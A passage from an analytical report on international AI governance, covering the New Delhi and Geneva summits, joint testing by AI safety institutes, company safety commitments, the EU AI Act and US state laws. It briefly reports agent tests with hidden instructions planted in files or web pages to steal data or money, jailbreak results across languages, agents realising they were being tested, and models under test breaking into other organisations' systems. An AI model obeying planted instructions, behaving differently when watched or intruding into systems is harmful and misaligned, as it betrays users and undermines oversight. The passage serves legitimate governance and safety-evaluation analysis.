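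The Americans also wanted to promote their AI exports. Kratsios announced new finance for developing countries that import American AI, a scheme to include their leading companies in American export packages, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps, the US volunteer programme. He told governments that no country could realistically build every layer of AI for itself. On the same day, the United States and India signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply. Rejecting the host's declaration would have conflicted with these efforts to build ties.

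Kratsios had also warned governments against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". The declaration imposed no duties, so it seems to fit that description. The administration probably saw no downside to signing it.

The United States returned as a signatory, but the text had moved towards American policy rather than the other way round. The agreement had the widest membership of the series but was one of the least demanding, and it contained even less on safety than the Paris text. Because it demanded so little, the American signature does not show whether Washington would accept compulsory testing.

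### What wide membership is worth

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and said the American endorsement showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed loss of control and risks to national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). DFRLab listed what it found missing, including enforceable safety standards, a shared research agenda and mechanisms to deal with bias, surveillance and lost jobs.

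AFP quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was to have any at all. But Nolan links a very similar remark to the separate promises that companies made at the summit, so Russell may not have been talking about the declaration.

DFRLab gives a better defence, arguing that governments never designed these summits to produce binding standards, and that New Delhi moved the discussion away from a few elite capitals. Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America helped shape it, and health, farming and education got attention that debates about extreme risk rarely give them. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, similarly describe a serious case that the future of AI shouldn't be decided only in Washington and Beijing. Rumman Chowdhury,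 who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo, as praise, that no credible Western summit would have had the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

Wider participation also has practical value. Officials in countries that only buy frontier AI are likely to notice failures that its developers miss, especially in local languages. A shared collection of tests could help a country that has no AI safety institute. But DFRLab noted that civil society and workers' organisations were weakly represented even in New Delhi.

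More signatories do not bring much more influence over the leading AI companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out to Perrigo that a few firms in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China develop nearly all frontier systems, so those two governments have little need to listen to anyone else. The Montreal Protocol grew stricter as it gained members, but the New Delhi signatories have neither binding limits to tighten nor trade measures to attract outsiders. India could have asked the 90 countries for something small and verifiable, such as a yearly report on serious AI incidents, to see who was willing. The United States might then have declined to sign, and perhaps many others. The meeting itself was a real gain for countries that earlier summits had left out, but the declaration is much harder to defend.

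### Proposals for a steadier series

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues, a group of 30 researchers that included the British official in charge of the Bletchley summit, proposed four reforms that would each take some freedom away from the host. They wanted a small core staff that would stay from one summit to the next, a steering group of leading AI countries, an agenda covering several years, and meetings between summits to check on progress.

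The staff would keep records and follow up on promises, while the host added people of its own. The cost is a minor obstacle. Five people at 200,000 Swiss francs each would cost a million francs a year, whereas the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event alone at about 6 million. Finding an organization to house the staff is harder. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has done similar work for other forums, but China is not a member and might not trust it.

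The steering group would split each summit in two. A core of 15 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, would set the agenda on advanced AI, and the host would run a second track on public benefits with many more guests. This would have kept the original subject on the agenda when a host had other interests, but it would also have created the kind of exclusive club that developing countries resent.

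American policy has since exposed a bigger problem with a steering group. From January 2025, the group would have included an administration that rejects global governance of AI, and given it far more say over the agenda than it has as a guest. As hosts, France and India could write a text without asking the US first. A steering group makes the summits steadier when its leading members want roughly the same thing, but otherwise it may just give the most reluctant of them a veto.

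Velasco and colleagues modelled the longer agenda on the EU, where three successive presidencies agree on a common 18-month programme. The hosts would have to compromise with each other, the largest could dominate, and all three would be slower to react to new technology. The summits have also grown further apart. Seoul came about seven months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, New Delhi a year after Paris, and Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi. An 18-month programme would now cover little more than the gap between two summits.

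Tracking past promises looks like the most useful of these ideas for the effort involved. Somebody would publish a list of promises, showing who was responsible for each, when it was due and what had happened. The Seoul thresholds would have been listed as overdue in February 2025, and France would have had to explain why or drop them openly. A university could keep such a list without any government's permission, though officials would have less reason to answer its questions. A list can't make a host care about somebody else's promise, and even if every reform were adopted, hosts would still have the final say over what their summits produced.

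The summits have gained some continuity without reform. The proposals called for governments to name hosts three summits ahead, and by February 2026 they had named the next two. Switzerland prepared its bid with India, and Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the Emirates. But countries can cooperate on hosting more easily than they can agree on substance, and the Swiss cabinet set the strategic direction of its summit at its own meeting.

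### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Geneva's Palexpo conference centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety is back in a host's stated aims, though "safe use" emphasises the people who apply AI rather than the companies that develop it.

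Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the summit as the cabinet's delegate. She knows how to run a scientific institution that depends on many governments. The earlier summits required that kind of cooperation for a few days at most. The cabinet has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcome, a sensible precaution after Perrigo and others compared the New Delhi summit to a trade fair.

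Rösti announced the date in July 2026 at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance. He said that Switzerland would stress the participation of developing countries and that governance had to be workable, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). People at a Swiss consultation that spring had asked for transparency about who sets the agenda and chooses the participants, and for working groups that would start well before the summit (ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026)). The government has since opened preparatory events to companies, researchers and civil society, but the host still does the drafting.

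Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, wrote in November that the summit must produce more than a nice group photo (Andrey 2026, in *Parldigi direkt*). Swiss officials say they have left room in the framework for new developments. Risk thresholds could therefore return in Geneva, three years after ministers in Seoul set out to propose them, but only if Switzerland puts them on the agenda.

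## Shared testing and shared science

Officials who test AI models can continue their work whether or not a summit host is interested in it. But they faced a threat in January 2025, when the United States, which had chaired their network since its launch two months earlier, changed its president and its AI policy. The network has kept all ten members, but American testers gradually took less part in its joint tests. In June 2026, the White House reportedly told them to stop publishing their findings on frontier models.

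### What an AI safety institute does

Staff at an AI safety institute give an advanced model questions and tasks to find out what it could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They also try to get past its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* says the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and had just tested publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy.

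An institute can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's help to test a closed model before release. In autumn 2024, Anthropic gave the American and British institutes early access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they sent the company their findings before it released the model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two institutes ran separate tests and published only the American results on biology.

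Developers often give American testers versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). This lets the testers see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. By May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

### The International Network

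The testing bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, fifteen days after Donald Trump won the election. The members were the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya was new to the group. China was not a member, and Germany and Italy were not listed, although both had joined the Statement of Intent in Seoul.

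NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists their priorities as safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as fake images. That total seems to count only one year of a four-year Korean commitment. It also includes $3.8 million that was to come through USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

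### Three joint tests

The members published three joint tests in nine months.

| Published | Leaders | American role | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Joint leader | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, performance in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, cybersecurity |
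| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | None | Two unnamed models in the main strand | AI agents: fraud, data leaks, cybersecurity |

The first exercise was a trial run to compare methods. The three institutes gave the same model public question sets that they knew were probably too easy for it. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model first scored 89.9% on school maths problems in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the Americans' test. The institutes shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

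The countries deliberately tested reading comprehension in different ways. The Americans wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 in Singapore's version and 73.3 in Britain's. If governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 80, only the United States would have acted. Governments that agree on a risk threshold therefore also need to agree on how to test models against it.

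*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test. The institutes chose about 700 English prompts from public datasets, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). They translated these into nine other languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the prompts through both models, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People from the institutes then judged the answers in their own languages, and their verdict counted where they disagreed with the AI judge.

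The reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and jailbreaks were the main problem. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, which the testers had not expected.

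The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. When asked whether a named person's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test, one model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge passed this answer, but the human reviewer failed it.

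Local knowledge also helped catch a problem that a single central laboratory could easily have missed. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement in their country, because the poem's copyright had expired there.

The third test covered agents. The members published it at their meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). As Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, testers gave each agent simulated tools and 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless but involved a file or web page with a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was ambiguous enough that a careless agent could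 send private information to the wrong person.

On fraud and data leaks, the larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool badly, as well as by doing something dangerous, so these figures don't separate danger from incompetence. The testers ran each model only once in each language, and a difference of two percentage points meant about three tasks. AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Some agents also realised that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

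*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did the work in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent test, but Singapore ran them, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. The published reports may understate what the smaller participants did. Still, only Singapore and Britain led and ran tests in all three, so joint testing depends heavily on two governments. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and a part of the exercise to lead.

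### Three new names

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They also announced a criminal misuse team shared with the interior ministry. These changes narrowed the official mandate, but they were mostly changes in wording, since the institute had already been testing for cyber and biological dangers in 2024. It later led the cybersecurity part of the July 2025 test, with more credited authors than in February.

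The American renaming went further, though it changed the stated purpose of the work far more than the work itself. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new instructions were to improve the security of AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards and act as companies' main contact in government. It renegotiated its testing agreements with developers to match. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it now takes part in the network to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". But it still tested models for dangerous abilities, and the group of agencies that helps it kept growing, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government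 Taskforce* records.

CAISI had more serious trouble in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Burns's former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

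Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about the reported pause. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. Some politicians who care most about staying ahead evidently support testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the June order's classified cyber tests and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Officials finished the framework for voluntary testing in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some open measurement work continued, and NIST announced a new evaluation platform in July (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*,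 2026).

The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. All ten members stayed, and Britain became coordinator. In 2024 the members had said they wanted a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* instead describes the aim as measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do.

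The network's output also shifted from joint tests to guidance, a change that began before the network was renamed. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025. In February 2026 the members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state their purpose, report uncertainty and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

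The members left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning an account of how what it measures could lead to real harm. A test of general ability can do without one, but it is odd for bodies that governments founded to study dangers to leave this question open. The members completed their first full guidance that summer and met in Seoul. The guidance covers problems from the first joint test, including inference settings, scoring and how hard to push a model for its best performance (UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

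### The International AI Safety Report

Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio write the scientific assessment that governments commissioned after Bletchley. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do with summaries from the UN's climate panel. This makes the report quicker to produce but easier for a government to disown.

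The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on 29 January 2025. *AI Governance Shifts as Nations Address Safety and Oversight* says 30 countries had commissioned it. The United States and China both backed it. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared on 3 February 2026 and has 220 pages and 1,451 references. It found much more evidence for several risks than there had been a year earlier, and concluded that methods for managing them had improved but were still inadequate.

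Britain, China and the EU backed the second edition of the report on AI's dangers. Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to. Some accounts count more than 30 countries as backers, while others seem to include the EU, the OECD and the UN in that number. The United States does belong to a testing network that does not include China.

The report was still published after it lost American support, because its writers didn't need any government's consent, but the loss probably makes its findings easier to ignore in Washington. The report relies heavily on Britain. The British government commissioned the second edition, and the secretariat sits in its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Losing British support could do more damage than losing American support has, although the UN now has its own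 scientific panel.

### What rivals might study together

In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from rival countries and companies to agree on priorities for safety research. They produced the Singapore Consensus, which covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as keeping them interruptible.

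More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the text. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and people from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. Nobody is listed as working for CAISI. Chinese and American researchers can evidently still agree on a research agenda, but they did so as individuals, and the text does not commit their employers or governments.

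Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals can share much of this research "at little to no competitive cost", except where it involves sensitive intellectual property. Their case is strongest for open-weight models, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A dangerous model released in one country is soon available everywhere, so every government gains from better ways to filter weapons knowledge out of training data or permanently remove it from trained models. They also favour shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, worldwide screening of DNA orders, and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

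Work on some of the other priorities would be harder to share. A tougher test of hacking ability gives a rival something to train against, and a study of how far a model helps a would-be weapon maker may itself contain dangerous information. Canada's institute, writing as part of the network's 2026 work, recommends being open about methods while withholding sensitive datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. Rivals will probably find general methods and defences easier to share than evidence about the worst dangers.

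### Standards that an innovation-first government can accept

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as running a test or reporting its result. Governments that dislike regulation can often accept standards, because companies help to write them and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Standards can also reduce costs, but Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and argue that firms no longer know which ones to follow. If several countries build the same standard into their rules, trade becomes easier, new companies face fewer barriers and firms have less reason to look for the most lenient regulator.

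The Trump administration has used this route. The network's guidance builds mainly on NIST's own publication on evaluation practice, and NIST said that the members' earlier consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The United States can therefore shape how other countries test AI without taking on any obligations, which gives it a good reason to stay in the network. Work on standards can also include China, since China and the United States both take part in the AI committee run by ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies.

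Standards work best for questions of method. Engineers can agree on how to measure whether a model helps a beginner make a pathogen, but the amount of help that should block a release depends on how much risk a government will accept.

### How far cheap and quiet cooperation can go

The network's record gives some support to the claim that technical work lasts because it requires little from governments and attracts little attention. The network has survived new leaders in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea. As the worked example of three states suggested, a government has little reason to abandon something that requires almost nothing from it. The American government objected to the Paris statement's language on inclusion and the UN, but it has much less to object to in a guide to scoring benchmarks.

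Low visibility protects this work less once the results become important. The White House largely left CAISI's testing alone in 2025 but intervened in 2026, when models had become much better at finding software flaws and the results mattered to national security and large companies. The joint tests were easy to share partly because they revealed little that a government would want to keep secret. They used public datasets, and the first two used models that anyone could download.

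China's absence weakens the network because Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models. Excluding China would be easier to defend if the members were exchanging secret results, which they may do in private, but nothing in the three published tests required it. The Singapore Consensus and the safety report partly make up for China's absence, but neither lets officials from both countries test the same model together.

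Dependence on companies is harder to avoid. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a developer that disliked an institute's findings could withhold its next model. Institutes could test models that are already public, but they would then find dangers only after release. Legal powers to demand access would solve this for the country that has them, though not for its partners.

Nobody has to act on what the testers find. Bengio and colleagues note that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so better science will not be enough without stronger incentives to use it. In the multilingual test, the institutes named the two models but did not say which results belonged to which. In the July 2025 test of fraud and data leaks, they did not name the models. Both agents failed more than half of their tasks on average, yet no developer had to answer for it. Governments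 still have not agreed on thresholds for acting on such results, and the pledge on common evaluation that a smaller group made in November 2026 does not set any.

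## Company promises and domestic laws that work without a treaty

Governments have never agreed on what a developer should do when tests show that a model is dangerous. Some companies have set their own limits instead, and a few legislatures have since made similar duties mandatory. Most frontier developers sell the same models in many countries, so a precaution taken to comply with EU or California law can also benefit people whose governments have not agreed to any rules.

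### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. The next day, ministers in Seoul issued a statement in which they set out to develop risk thresholds. China's government did not join it, so only the companies' promise included a participant from China.

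Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, the framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below them, which was stricter than anything a government had accepted.

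However, the companies choose their own thresholds. Under the text, these should align with international agreements that the companies' home governments have joined, but governments never produced any thresholds to align with. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why, and may withhold details that are too commercially sensitive. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but checking whether the company followed it is much harder because most of the evidence belongs to the company.

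The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added more companies to the official list before the Paris summit. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts 20 in all. Shortly after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from 12 of them, one still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its own devices. The other six had published nothing. They included three Chinese companies (Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax) and Mistral, France's best-known AI company.

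In December 2025 METR still listed 12 frameworks, and the same eight of the 20 companies lacked one. The deadline seems to have worked for companies that meant to comply, but it had no effect on the rest after it passed. The companies still did better than the ministers, who missed the same deadline without producing any proposals.

The frameworks are fairly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the best, Anthropic's, earned about a third of the marks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites a separate tracker of the Seoul promises, in which Anthropic got a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. These graders set a higher standard than the companies had agreed to, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. A company could leave out much of what the graders looked for and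 still say it had kept them.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies endorsed two Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which were less demanding than the previous promises. The first, as Nolan describes it, was to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. The second was to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam among the signatories, and IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* adds three more Indian developers, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

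The language commitment has some value for safety because safeguards are often weaker outside English, as the International Network's joint test showed, and a developer that tests only in English would miss this. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment a clear though non-binding requirement and credit it to years of work by researchers and campaigners.

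A promise to "strengthen" testing is still very hard to break, since any extra test counts. The usage commitment is easier to check in that anyone can see whether a report appears, but only the company has the records behind its figures. Neither commitment requires anyone to hold back a model, whatever the tests find. The Seoul promise did, so a company under pressure from rivals would have the most reason to abandon it.

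### How European law reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An American developer can avoid the Act only by giving up European customers.

The duties grow with the amount of computing used to train a model. According to CSIS, a developer whose model took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can place a model below this threshold in the stricter group if it considers the model dangerous enough. Xinhua's *EU to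 expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control among the risks that developers must address.

The act describes these duties only in broad terms. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains them in detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised, simpler way to show that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

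By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company also commits an offence if it refuses to answer a request.

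The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about the incidents of that summer, in which their models got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The law's clearest practical advantage over the Seoul promises is that a government can demand a better account from a company when it is dissatisfied with the first.

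Legal experts dispute whether the act covers those incidents. One likely difficulty is that the models were being tested when they did the damage, whereas the act is mainly about models that companies put on the market. The AI Office is also short of staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Companies with far larger safety teams will often know more about a model than the officials who question them.

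### Three American state laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, but three states have passed their own. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a much stricter bill. New York followed that December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026.

| Law | Main duties on frontier developers | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Start |
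|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, secure models; outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
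| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus independent audits | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

A developer can meet many of these requirements with one set of documents. CSIS compared these laws with the Seoul commitments and several other texts, and found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication in some form, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks. Legislators have in effect made the main Seoul promise law, with penalties for breaking it.

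The laws differ more in what they cover. California and New York regulate only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10²⁶ in public estimates and around fifteen more between the two thresholds, so the EU's strict rules covered about six times as many. The state laws also deal only with catastrophes, defined as harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Helping to manipulate an election could therefore count as a serious problem for a model under European law but not under Californian law.

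Outside evaluation was the most contested duty. Legislators in California and New York put it in their bills but later removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois kept it. The European code requires it unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies said the requirement went beyond the act even with these exceptions. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

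### Pressure on the laws from Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration criticised the European code when the Commission confirmed it in August 2025, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Later that month, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The threat was serious for Europe, which needs both the American market and American chips.

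It did not stop the rules on frontier models. The Commission began enforcing them on the date set in the act and was questioning American developers within weeks. But the EU postponed other parts of the law through amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The same amendments also tightened the law by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

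It is hard to say how much Washington contributed to the delay, because European companies also wanted it and preparations were behind schedule. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its contact point for supervision, a step due seven months earlier. Most important for frontier safety, the postponement did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Brussels's shift toward putting innovation first has so far set back the law on everyday uses of AI more than the law on severe risks.

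American states have faced more direct pressure. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, then dropped it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws.

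A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the campaign depends on the courts and Congress. Illinois passed its law seven months after the order, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The state laws have survived so far, but Congress could override all three at once. That would do little harm to safety if Congress replaced them with a national law containing the same four elements, as CSIS hopes. If Congress overrode them without a replacement, European law would be the only one of the four laws left.

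### Can one market's rules replace an agreement?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when global companies find it easier to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. If this happened with frontier AI, disagreements at the summits would matter much less, because one willing government with a large market could set the standard for everyone.

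European law gave officials a new right to question OpenAI about its practices, but it is not clear that the law changed those practices much. OpenAI signed the EU AI Act's GPAI Code and, just before enforcement began, explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code's requirements (Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). But OpenAI had published a safety framework before the code existed.

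CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why the laws are so alike. The first influential text was American, Biden's order of October 2023, and most of the state bills keep its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Many of the same people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio supported the vetoed Californian bill before working on the European code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University helped write both the code's transparency chapter and the report that guided California's second attempt. Largely the same companies lobbied over each text. Legislators kept the measures that developers already used and dropped several that developers opposed, including a requirement to have a way to shut a model down. The laws therefore do more to spread existing practice to slower companies than to raise the standard for the leading ones.

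Meta refused to sign the European code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Meta still has to prove that it complies with the act, without the lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that Bertuzzi expected signatories to get.

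In June 2026, Meta was the last large American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews of its models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. The reviews were voluntary, so the administration could press Meta but could not make it take part. Meta had refused both the American and European governments, but it still had a legal duty only in Europe.

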